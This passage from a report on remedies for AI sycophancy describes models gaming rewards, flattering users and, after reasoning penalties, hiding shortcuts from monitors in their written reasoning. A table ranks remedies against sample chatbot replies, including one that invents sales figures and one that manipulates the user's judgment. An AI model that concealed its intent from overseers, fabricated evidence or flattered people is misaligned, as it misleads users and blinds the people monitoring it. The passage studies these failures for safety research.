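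Penalties can go wrong in a similar way, as happened with the agent that outwitted the tampering detector. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so from the transcripts alone the penalty would have seemed largely successful. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this case as a reason it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern in a model penalized for reasoning about cheating, which learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

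Such penalties change what developers can see in a model's written reasoning, which is one of the few places where an aim of pleasing the grader shows up. A company that penalized its chatbot for writing "the user will like this" could end up with the same flattery and less evidence about its cause. Højmark and colleagues cite related 2025 findings by Schoen and colleagues that training against misbehavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

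Other remedies fail in ways that are harder to notice. With the safety data and filters that Williams and colleagues tried, developers could have seen their chosen measure improve while harmful behavior continued.

The table shows the remedies applied to the four replies about the business plan. In it, the founder rates the replies unless the remedy uses another rater.

| Reply | Remedies that would reach it | Remedies that would leave it |
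|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the flaw | None needed. Informed raters and hindsight ratings would make it more common | A rule against changing users' beliefs would wrongly suppress it |
| 2. Praises the plan | Hindsight ratings; an outside expert's rating; an agreement penalty, if something detects the false endorsement; consistency training, if the chatbot names the flaw for strangers; steering against praise | Decoupled approval; rewards based on a safe policy; MONA, unless the overseer values the warning more; steering against false agreement |
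| 3. Backs the plan with made-up sales figures | Critics that check the figures; debate; hindsight ratings | Decoupled approval; MONA, if the overseer believes the figures; steering against praise |
| 4. Talks the user into judging plans by boldness | MONA, when the payoff comes in later replies; rewards based on a safe policy; raters outside the conversation who recognize the tactic | Hindsight ratings from a founder who still prizes boldness; decoupling by itself, because persuasion raises some ratings and lowers others |
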